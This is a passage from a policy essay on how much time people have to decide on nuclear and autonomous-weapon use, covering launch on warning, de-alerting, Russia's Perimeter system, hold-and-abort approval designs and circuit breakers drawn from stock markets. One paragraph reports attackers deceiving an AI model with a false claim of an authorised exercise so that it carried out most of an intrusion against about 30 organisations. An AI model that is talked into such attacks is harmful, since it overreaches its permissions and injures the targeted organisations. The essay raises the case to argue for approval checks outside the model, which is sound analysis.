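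Finding a submarine once is also not enough to destroy it. By the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived, a submarine moving at 10 km per hour could be anywhere within 5 km of its last known position, and a missile-carrying truck moving at 40 km per hour could be 20 km away. The attacker has to keep tracking the target and redirect the weapon in flight, or already have forces close by, such as an attack submarine following the target. AI may help more against trucks, because it can search satellite images within seconds and trucks mostly stay on roads. The defender can respond with decoys, tunnels, quieter engines or more launchers.

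These countermeasures may protect the forces without reassuring the states that own them. As Rendall and colleagues pointed out, fear of tracking can make a state quick to strike even if the tracking does not work. A government might also act on what it expects a rival to have in five years. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of a race to build AI that matches the best people at every mental task. A state that expects its rival to gain lasting superiority has a reason to attack first, and having a safe submarine force today would not entirely remove that reason.

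### Deciding after the first explosions

A government with survivable forces can give up launch on warning and decide on retaliation only after warheads have landed. Its leaders would gain hours or days to decide, and a false alarm from a faulty chip or a training tape would not lead to retaliation because there would be no nuclear explosions. Blair wanted the United States to remove launch on warning from the president's options. Dvorkin (2015), a former official of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, wanted the United States and Russia to stop rehearsing such launches as well.

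A country that waits could lose its silo-based missiles in an attack. The United States has about 400 of them, most carrying one warhead. Public estimates suggest that about eight US submarines are usually at sea with roughly 90 warheads each, so a president who waited would still have some 700 warheads. Any enemy that 1,100 warheads would deter would probably also be deterred by 700.

A better argument for the silos is that the submarines might have a flaw nobody has noticed. The submarines all carry the same type of missile, and an enemy might have found a way to track them. The silos are insurance against that. They also complicate an attack, since an enemy would probably aim two warheads at each silo and use up 800. The silos would absorb those warheads even if the United States had no plan to launch early. The insurance argument does require launching before impact, but only if the submarines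 have failed.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, describe other drawbacks of relying on retaliation after an attack. The first strike would kill many Americans, and it might also kill the country's leaders and damage its command system. The deaths are a weak objection to waiting, because launching on warning would not stop the warheads already in flight. The possible loss of the leadership is a more serious objection and a reason to spend money on successors and communications, though Lowther and McGiffin think new weapons may defeat these too.

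The Soviet Union had a procedure that fell between launching on warning and waiting for the attack to end. Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet strategic programmes from the 1960s, described it to a Western-based researcher. On warning of an attack, leaders could issue a "preliminary command" that raised readiness and made a launch physically possible, but officers could launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to Khromov, the main plan was to retaliate after the attack, partly because this gave more time to decide.

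Launching while warheads were still falling required missiles that could survive nearby explosions. The Soviet Union strengthened the electronics and body of its heaviest missile so that it could fly through a mushroom cloud, and Khromov said this programme cost as much as hardening the silos. If his account is right, the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than people usually suppose. Barrett and colleagues would also have overestimated the Russian part of the risk, because they assumed that the Russian system works like the American one. But Khromov was describing Soviet practice, and Russia's 2020 nuclear policy lists reliable data on a missile launch as a condition that could justify nuclear use, which sounds much more like launch on warning.

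### Taking weapons off alert

A government that distrusts its own promise to wait can make a quick launch impossible by de-alerting, which means changing weapons or procedures so that launching takes longer. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair proposed taking all US nuclear forces off alert and separating warheads from missiles. Under Global Zero's *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (2018), which Blair wrote with two colleagues, submarines would go from being ready to launch within minutes to needing 24 to 72 hours, and silo missiles would come off alert while the United States retired them over ten years. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* also recommends taking missiles off "hair-trigger" alert.

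The methods differ in how long they take to reverse and how easily a rival could notice. Apart from Global Zero's figure for submarines, the times below are rough estimates.

| Method | What crews must do before launching | Delay | Could a rival notice them doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switches in silos | Drive to each silo and reset the switch | Hours | Perhaps, from the vehicles |
| Submarines on modified alert | Restore equipment or sail within range | 24 to 72 hours | Hardly |
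| Warheads in separate storage | Transport and fit each warhead | Days for a few missiles, weeks for hundreds | Yes, from satellites |

Governments have done some of this before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that about 500 Soviet missiles would also come off alert. Neither country then raced to put its forces back on alert. But the Cold War was ending, and the United States was about to scrap the 450 missiles anyway, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

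The main objection is that if both sides begin to restore their weapons in such a crisis, the one that finishes first could attack while the other is still unprepared. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration gave this as a reason for rejecting lower alert rates. It is the same argument Schelling made about moving troops by train in 1914, applied to moving warheads by truck.

A small example shows when the objection holds. Suppose two countries each have 400 de-alerted silo missiles with three warheads apiece, and each can make 20 missiles ready per day. If one country secretly starts a day early, it has 60 usable warheads, enough to aim two at each of 30 enemy silos. With a five-day lead, it could attack 150 silos. If the other country has only silo missiles, it must watch for the slightest sign of preparation and respond at once. If it also has four submarines at sea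 that nobody can find, it could still retaliate after losing the silos, even if the submarines needed three days to get ready, so it has little reason to race.

The race is dangerous when weapons are vulnerable while off alert, so a country should secure its submarines and communications before it de-alerts its silos. De-alerting is much riskier for countries without such submarines. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. According to the Pentagon, it is now building up its silos and moving towards launch on warning, as one would expect if it had begun to doubt that its smaller force would survive an attack.

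Slow and visible steps also help, because a rival who can see warheads leaving storage has days to ask why. But they help only if each side can check that the other has de-alerted, which is a problem for diplomacy. A few hidden missiles would not matter much against a country with submarines at sea, but they could be decisive against one without. De-alerting has another drawback that advocates tend to mention less. In a crisis, a leader may want to restore some weapons to alert simply as a precaution, and the rival will have to guess whether that is the only reason.

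### Removing the fastest missiles

Treaties can also remove the weapons that leave the least time to decide. In December 1983 the United States began installing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Thompson (2009) writes in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. The United States said the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officers believed it could. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The remaining American land-based missiles took about half an hour to reach Moscow from the United States, although submarines could still fire from nearby.

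The treaty had drawbacks for the United States, because it also banned missiles with conventional warheads and did not bind China, which built many missiles of the banned types. The Trump administration withdrew in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge.

Both countries have since brought such missiles back. The US Army took a launcher for them to the Philippines in April 2024, and that July the United States and Germany announced that American missiles would begin deploying to Germany in 2026. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and said in December 2025 that Oreshnik had entered service in Belarus. By the formula for flight times, a ballistic missile would take a little over seven minutes to fly from Minsk to Berlin, or about eight including the engine burn.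 The planned American missiles carry conventional warheads, but Russian officers could not confirm that from a radar track.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Governments can do that without a treaty, which is an advantage at present. Kimball notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 and that the Trump administration has since held no constructive talks with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

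Lowther and McGiffin interpret the history of the INF Treaty differently. One of their options is to put fast missiles near an adversary's borders, so that its leaders feel the same pressure and agree to negotiate. They say this is in essence how the treaty came about. They may be partly right, since Pershing II did give the Soviet Union something to bargain for. But for the four years between the first deployment and the treaty, Soviet leaders had less time to judge any warning of an attack, and both sides' safety depended on that judgment. Lowther and McGiffin also acknowledge that the strategy fails if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part.

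A ban on testing depressed trajectories would cost less. At short range, if a missile leaves at an angle θ to the ground, its time in flight is roughly

flight time ≈ √(2R × tan θ ÷ g)

The earlier formula assumes a launch angle of 45 degrees, where tan θ is 1. At that angle, a missile takes nearly 11 minutes to travel 2,000 km. At 20 degrees it takes 6.4 minutes, although it must leave about 25 percent faster to travel as far. A flatter path also exposes the warhead to more heat and drag, so a navy would be unlikely to trust it for a surprise attack without test flights. Radars and satellites can observe such flights, so a ban on them, which Gronlund and Wright proposed in 1992, would be fairly easy to check. The ban would preserve about four minutes of flight time. However, a desperate government might use an untested path anyway, and no nuclear powers have yet agreed to the ban.

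### When a shield buys time

Missile defence can make waiting safer if an attack is small. The alarms began with two reported missiles in June 1980, five in 1983 and one in 1995. A president who expects to shoot down a few missiles has less reason to fear that they will kill the leadership or cut communications, and can wait to see whether they are real. This is the best argument for the first stage of Golden Dome, however much time it leaves for a human decision to fire.

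Suppose each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If their failures are independent, four interceptors stop one warhead 96 percent of the time, and 20 interceptors, four per warhead, stop all five warheads in an attack 81 percent of the time. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others, so the real figures could be much lower. Still, even a mediocre defence could make a small attack less frightening.

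An adversary may see the same shield as preparation for a first strike. A shield that can stop 50 warheads would stop only 3 percent of an attack with 1,500. But if its owner strikes first and leaves the enemy with 75, the shield could stop two-thirds of the retaliation. Thompson reports that Soviet leaders reasoned this way about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. They thought it could never stop a full attack, so it made sense only as a defence against the Soviet forces that survived an American first strike. Reagan's diaries suggest that he sincerely thought the shield would bring peace, but Soviet leaders could not read them. As Thompson observes, Reagan would have called the shield defensive whatever his intentions.

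An adversary who draws this conclusion may build more missiles or prepare to launch them on warning. The shield's owner has then gained time to decide in one kind of crisis but made its opponent quicker to launch in another, and a false alarm in the opponent's warning system could kill just as many people.

Shields that protect weapons instead of cities avoid much of this problem. In 1975 the United States briefly operated interceptors around missile silos in North Dakota. Such a defence helps a country's missiles survive a first strike but does little to protect its cities from retaliation, so it gives the opponent less reason for alarm. However, voters are unlikely to be enthusiastic about a costly shield that does not protect them. The opponent would also need to be sure that the interceptors could not be moved or extended to cover the cities.

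### Perimeter

The Soviet Union found another way to make waiting safer. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, guaranteed retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Thompson's account of how it worked comes largely from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it.

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on. Otherwise it lay semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
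3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff, the top military command. If the links worked and some time passed without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If that person chose to launch, command missiles took off and radioed launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they flew over them.

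Blair's 1993 account, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes more automation. The General Staff first sent part of the unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow. When the station's equipment detected explosions and a break in communications, it formed the launch order itself, and the small team there had only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Missiles in the field could then fire without action by their local crews. In a test of the system on 13 November 1984, the radio station sent an order to a command missile, which relayed it to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, and that missile launched.

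The accounts agree on the sensors and the command missiles but differ on whether anyone in the bunker could refuse to launch. Yarynich insisted that people there "can" launch, and said that the high command had rejected several designs that involved no humans. He had reason to present his work favourably, but he also knew it first-hand. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the system still existed but mattered less to Russian strategy than it had to Soviet strategy. He understood that it was not on hair-trigger alert.

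The designers' case for Perimeter is stronger than its nickname suggests. If leaders saw an ambiguous radar signal, they could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because there would be revenge whatever happened.

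The launch threshold is how probable a real attack must be before launching is worth the risk. It equals H ÷ (H + V), where H is the harm of a mistaken launch and V is the value of a timely one. Perimeter could raise this threshold by making retaliation almost certain even without an early launch, which would reduce V. Cutting V to a tenth would raise a threshold of 90 percent to about 99 percent.

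This benefit went only to Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, apparently even from its own arms negotiators, so an American president could not learn from it that a surprise attack on Moscow was pointless. The United States used more people and less machinery for much the same purpose. It kept aircraft in the air whose crews could launch a retaliatory strike, and it told the Soviet Union about them.

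### An American version

Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could destroy the US command system before a president can respond. They consider three options: stronger retaliatory forces, fast missiles near an adversary, and attacking first when intelligence suggests an enemy is about to strike. They find serious drawbacks in each and offer AI as a fourth. A president would choose responses beforehand, and the AI would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

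Proponents of the American system say it would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. But Soviet leaders could wait because Perimeter required explosions and a loss of communications before launch. The American system would remove that requirement and launch on warning, without asking the president. It would also depend on the sensors that stealthy missiles are designed to evade, and could not assess an attack those sensors missed.

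An earlier Soviet attempt to automate assessment is not encouraging. The program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their view that the United States was aggressive, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

Lowther and McGiffin concede that nobody can train such a system through repeated nuclear wars, as engineers trained a program to play Go through repeated games, and that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They say their main concern is to make people face the problem, whichever solution they choose. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

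US policy has so far been in line with O'Brien's view. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers points out that a provision of the 2025 defence law calls for the same. Chris McGuire, a ChinaTalk guest who worked on the issue in the White House, thinks that AI belongs throughout early warning but that the choice to launch "must stay with the president". ChinaTalk's introduction adds that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. There is some support for that claim, since Russia relies more on land-based missiles and NATO submarines can get closer to Moscow than Russian ones can easily get to Washington.

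### Automation as a threat

A government might also want automated retaliation to make its nuclear threats more credible. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a computer will launch automatically, the leader no longer has to seem willing to commit suicide. Strategists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that he can't swerve.

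Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague threat, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or an AI system would launch automatically. The members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

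| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy Russia | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 11% | No significant difference | Support 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

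The 2023 participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might well have an override. Oddly, the MPs thought a nuclear attack no more likely under automation but were still less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. With only 117 MPs, the difference could also be partly chance. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In 2023, 56 percent of participants thought Russia would probably carry out an explicit threat, compared with 35 percent for the vague one.

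In the automated version of the story, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to confirm, so an automated threat might look like a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, and they found that explicit threats made the public more willing to increase military spending. But their results suggest that a government that built a system to help it wait could be tempted to use it for blackmail.

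### The last person who could refuse

An ordinary launch order passes through several people, any of whom might doubt it. Suppose four people each have an independent 20 percent chance of refusing a mistaken order. The chance that at least one refuses is 59 percent. If a system bypasses three of them, the chance falls to 20 percent, and if it bypasses all four, the chance is zero. Perimeter left one person in the chain according to Yarynich, though Blair's account suggests it may have left only a team following a procedure.

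The officer in Perimeter's bunker would also be badly placed to refuse. Petrov could compare the size of the supposed attack with what he knew of American strategy, and he could telephone his superiors. The officer would have dead telephone lines and sensor readings that indicated explosions. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a virus, an earthquake, a reactor accident and a power cut might together produce the same signs. Such a coincidence would be remarkable, and Yarynich relied on the officer to recognise it, but a soldier trained to follow a checklist might not.

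Leaders could reverse the decision to switch on Perimeter only while they were alive and in contact with the bunker, and either an attack or a fault could cut the links. If there had been a real attack, retaliation could no longer deter it, and an officer in the bunker might reasonably decide that killing millions more people would achieve nothing. A submarine commander might face the same choice, but would have days to listen for signs of a surviving government and would need the crew's help to launch.

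Perimeter was probably safer than a Soviet policy of launching on a doubtful radar signal, because it let several people wait before one of them had to choose. It was more dangerous than a survivable force under human command, which gives leaders time without leaving the decision to one isolated officer. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." That uncertainty would give a government that wanted its threat to be completely credible a reason to replace the officer with a machine.

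## Building a pause into weapons and command systems

If Yarynich was right, the officer in Perimeter's bunker served as a built-in pause. Designers can also build pauses into other weapons and command systems, for example by requiring a code to use a bomb or having software cancel an attack that nobody approves in time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable at which a panellist argued that responding slowly to a nuclear crisis can help to calm it by giving diplomats time to talk. But pause mechanisms guard against different mistakes, and some of the best known add hardly any time to think.

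### Locks and second keys

In 1960 members of Congress visited European air bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs. At some bases, only one American sentry guarded against an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon until somebody higher up sends the code, and on later models a few wrong codes disable the weapon.

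A two-person rule prevents anyone from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone. In a launch centre for US silo-based missiles, two officers must turn switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre normally has to send the same command. By public accounts, a command from only one centre starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the command. The designers wanted a launch to remain possible if an attack had destroyed the other centres.

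These safeguards can stop a thief, a rogue officer or one person's misreading of an order, but they do little to stop a president from ordering a launch too hastily. The code can be sent with the launch order, so the lock adds seconds at most, and the officers who handle the order check whether it is genuine without judging whether it is wise. Congress could extend the two-person rule to the president by requiring a second leader, such as the vice president, to agree. But if officers have a 90 percent chance of reaching each leader in time, and the two chances are independent, they have only an 81 percent chance of reaching both. This matters less if the country can wait to respond because its submarines would survive an attack.

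Armed forces have often disliked locks because a lost code could prevent a legitimate launch. US doctrine, which Shanahan quotes, requires nuclear command to be "timely" and "survivable" as well as "secure". Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its silo missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied that such a code had ever launched or enabled the missiles. If Blair was right, the locks were no real barrier to a launch during that time. Britain's missile submarines have no lock that needs a code from outside, because the people holding the code might die in an attack. Instead, a launch requires several members of the crew.

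### Limits on area, time and target

Limits on where and for how long a conventional weapon may search, and on what it may attack, keep the circumstances of an attack close to those the commander considered when authorising it, but they don't give anyone longer to decide about a particular target.

Suppose that a civilian lorry enters each square kilometre of a district about once every ten hours, and that a drone hunting military lorries cannot tell them apart. The number it will meet is roughly:

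civilian lorries met = lorries entering per km² per hour × area searched × hours searched

If the drone searches 4 km² for half an hour, it will meet 0.2 on average, or about one every five missions. If it searches 100 km² for six hours, it will meet 60. The figures are invented, but they show why area and duration need to be limited together, since a small area offers little protection if the weapon stays there for a week.

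Limits fail when the weapon miscalculates its position or misidentifies what its sensors detect. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals may lead it to search the wrong valley while its records show that it stayed inside the permitted area. A separate means of navigation would help reveal the error.

### A hold that ends in an abort

US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but nothing built into a weapon ensures that anyone exercises it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli (2026) argues that if a machine acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, though its commander must still answer for the result. Oktenli proposes that the system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort unless a person approves.

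Oktenli wants the approval check to sit outside the AI model, preferably in hardware that the model doesn't control. The reason is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers tricked a model by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. If people can trick a model into an attack, they can probably also trick it into acting as if it had permission. A separate check would still require an approval that only the commander could give.

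Whether an action needs approval would depend on the target. A system might collect sensor data or change position by itself, but a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings. Oktenli opposes slowing autonomous systems in general to human speed, because an adversary would not do the same. But holding an action for approval does slow it to human speed, so the proposal works only if few actions need approval.

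The hold must be long enough for a person to receive the request and judge it, but short enough that action is still possible when it ends. If a mobile launcher will stay put for ten minutes, the link takes one minute and the officer needs three, any hold between four and ten minutes will do. No hold can meet both conditions against the faster sea-skimming missile, and if the system aborts by default, the missile hits the ship. Abort defaults therefore suit strikes much better than interception.

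Oktenli also points out that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, which a check on each step will miss. In the imaginary clash in the strait, jamming a stray drone would probably not have counted as high-stakes. A designer could make the software count its own side's hostile acts and require approval for the third within ten minutes, however small it is. The software would need data only on what its own side had done.

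### Five seconds by law

Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. Armed services could require a longer pause where civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

The evidence for the lower end comes mostly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. For the upper end, Viteznik cites research on combat identification, in which people were significantly worse at telling friend from foe when positions were updated about ten seconds late. But those people were working from old information, whereas an officer waiting in front of a live screen receives newer information every second. The finding is therefore a weak reason to limit how long anyone waits, though it is a good reason to keep the screen current. Neither set of studies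 tested what a weapons officer can do in five seconds.

The proposal excludes systems that intercept munitions already in flight, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles from anti-tank rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could also waive the five-second minimum when operations require it. Viteznik concedes that a delay could be a disadvantage against China or Russia if they automate fully, but notes that US forces already work with slow data links and that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds. These existing delays don't remove the disadvantage, because the five seconds would be added to them.

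How much a five-second pause matters depends on the target. A fast attack boat at 50 knots covers about 130 metres in that time, which seldom matters if it is still several kilometres away. An aircraft at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 km. A fight between two tanks at close range may be over in less than five seconds, so their crews would need the waiver.

A five-second minimum would probably not have prevented the Patriot accident of 2003. Whether the crew had under ten seconds, as Viteznik writes, or about a minute, they could have observed the minimum and still fired. Viteznik acknowledges that it "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible".

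The exclusion for intercepting incoming missiles creates a worse difficulty, because it relies on the machine's label and so removes the pause when a wrong label could kill someone. Patriot's computer had labelled the Tornado an incoming anti-radiation missile, so firing at it would have been exempt. Firing at the phantom ballistic missile that led to the loss of the F/A-18 would also have been exempt. Congress could instead exempt only objects whose speed and path no piloted aircraft could match. That would still cover most rockets and shells, but crews would lose the exemption against some cruise missiles, which fly much like aircraft.

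The five-second minimum would also permit much of what worries its supporters. The 20-second reviews that an anonymous Israeli source described are four times as long as it requires. At five seconds each, one analyst could approve a list of 36,000 targets in 50 hours. And if ten recommendations reach one operator together, all ten pauses can run at once, leaving half a second of attention for each. Limiting each operator to one decision every five seconds would fix this last problem, but not the first two.

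Even so, the law would forbid a weapon from attacking people the instant its software recommends doing so, and an inspector could check compliance from the computer's records. The proposal doesn't specify what happens if the operator has not decided when the five seconds end, so it would do more good with Oktenli's abort default added.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have more experience than armed forces with stopping automated systems that react to one another. On 6 May 2010 US share prices, already down over 4 percent on the day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the causes. The blog Can Turtles Fly (2010) reprinted the report's summary, which gives this sequence of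 events.

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its software aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. A similar sale had once taken the fund more than five hours, and this one took 20 minutes.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. From 2:41 they began selling them again. Trading volume rose, so the fund's software sold faster. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.
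3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price dropped another 1.7 percent.
4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The fund's software worked as designed. It treated heavy trading as a sign of many buyers, when much of the trading was computers passing the same contracts back and forth. The drones and boats in the strait made a similar error when they treated each other's responses as evidence of an attack.

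Few people could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. But the halt interrupted the loop, and traders could enter, change or cancel orders during it, according to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner. Five seconds was enough because the loop was running in fractions of a second and buyers were available outside it, so the episode doesn't show that five seconds is long enough for human judgement. It is also a single event, and the price may have been about to turn anyway. CME Group disputes the importance given to the fund, which by its figures made less than 5 percent of sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall.

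Other pauses on the same afternoon made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but many stopped at about the same time, which left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a penny. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level.

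The regulators concluded that pausing a market can help but that many separate withdrawals can cause a crisis, according to the lessons Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted from the report. They introduced a five-minute halt for any major share that moved 10 percent within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought a five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after important news.

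### China's four days

China introduced circuit breakers for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved more than 5 percent, and for the day if it moved more than 7 percent, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a Bank of Finland research institute. Trading closed early on 4 January, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January.

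On the second occasion, the market closed after 13 minutes according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016), and after just under half an hour by other counts. The 15-minute halt explains most of the difference. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit within a minute or two. The regulator suspended the breakers that evening. Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* reported that its spokesman said the breakers had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

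One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. If the index is down 4.5 percent, anyone who may need cash that day has a reason to sell at once, and each sale brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derived it from a model in which price swings and trading increase sharply near the limit, and found market data consistent with the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares in China that also had their own price limits. On one measure, the magnet effect of those limits grew sixfold as the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide breaker.

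Not every analysis of the Chinese data finds a magnet effect, and prices might have collapsed that week under any rules. But the two limits were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so frightened investors had good reason to sell quickly. The limits in the United States are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent.

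Hui Chen questioned whether a market needs frequent pauses while it absorbs a major shock, according to MIT Sloan. Chicago's halt worked against a fall caused largely by computers reacting to one another. China's investors were also worried about the economy, and a 15-minute halt did not change that. The same distinction applies to a military pause, which can help if two automated forces are reacting to a faulty compass but may do harm if one side has really decided to attack.

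### From the exchange to the battlefield

In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, who have military or trading experience, propose a military circuit breaker. Treaties would require all military AI systems to contain one that responds to an "escalation metric", a score based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the score rose too fast, offensive systems on every side would pause or scale back. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could find out what was happening.

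Brown and colleagues acknowledge that war has no equivalent of the exchange, which can stop every trader at once. The other differences between markets and war are at least as important.

| | Stock market | War |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls the halt? | The exchange, for everyone trading there | Each side, for its own forces |
| What triggers it? | A price that everyone can see | Losses and threats, which each side counts differently |
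| What happens meanwhile? | Nobody trades, and people check for errors | Weapons already fired keep flying, and the enemy may keep firing |
| Who gains from it? | Most traders, if the fall was a mistake | Possibly the side that ignores it |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | Sometimes, by cancelling trades | No |

Brown and colleagues' metric would also be slow to respond. The number of combatants and fronts may hardly change in five minutes, though eleven boats could sink in that time. A count of missiles fired would respond sooner, but the two sides would have to agree on it while their sensors gave different readings.

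A government can still install a breaker in its own forces without a treaty. In the starting case of the earlier model, 30 automated responses brought the damage to about 180 times that of the first act. If the exchange stops after five responses, the total is under 8 times. A breaker on one side can achieve this if the other side's software fires only in reply. If it does not, the side that has paused will pay for it:

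hits taken during the pause = enemy's rate of fire × length of the pause × share that gets through

If the enemy fires one missile every 20 seconds and the defences let through a fifth of them, an average of three missiles will hit during a five-minute pause and 0.3 during a 30-second pause. Far fewer will hit if the pause stops only attacks and the interceptors keep working. A navy with better defences can therefore give its officers longer to decide.

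Brown and colleagues accept that a defender may suffer short-term defeats and argue that this is better than a wider war. A government whose territory is at stake may disagree, since an aggressor could seize an island during the pause and then offer to negotiate. Brown and colleagues suggest designing the metric to detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond proportionately. But if the breaker allows proportionate defence, it may not stop an exchange in which both sides think they are defending themselves.

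The magnet effect probably carries over from markets to weapons. A commander who knows that his weapons will pause after ten shots has a reason to do as much as he can with the first nine. If both sides know that a shared limit is near, each may fire early to be ahead when it is reached, which is Schelling's premium on haste. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a market halt has fewer side effects when it is triggered by volatility instead of a price level. The nearest military equivalent would be a limit on the rate of fire rather than the total, so that firing early brings the pause sooner and there is no reason to save shots. Keeping the limit secret would also weaken the magnet effect, but then an enemy could not tell a deliberate pause from a breakdown.

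The lesson about separate pauses applies to allies. If every air-defence battery in a coalition stops firing when it detects too many targets, a large raid could stop them all at once. A shared commander would have to keep some firing while others pause.

### How pauses fail

Waivers can become routine because a commander who waives the minimum time risks little, while one who keeps it may lose soldiers and have to explain why. Each waiver can be reasonable even though together they abolish the rule. An inspector would see the share of engagements under a waiver rise from, say, 3 percent to 70 percent over a campaign. Waivers that expire after a day and need a written reason would slow this down, as would reports to someone outside the chain of command.

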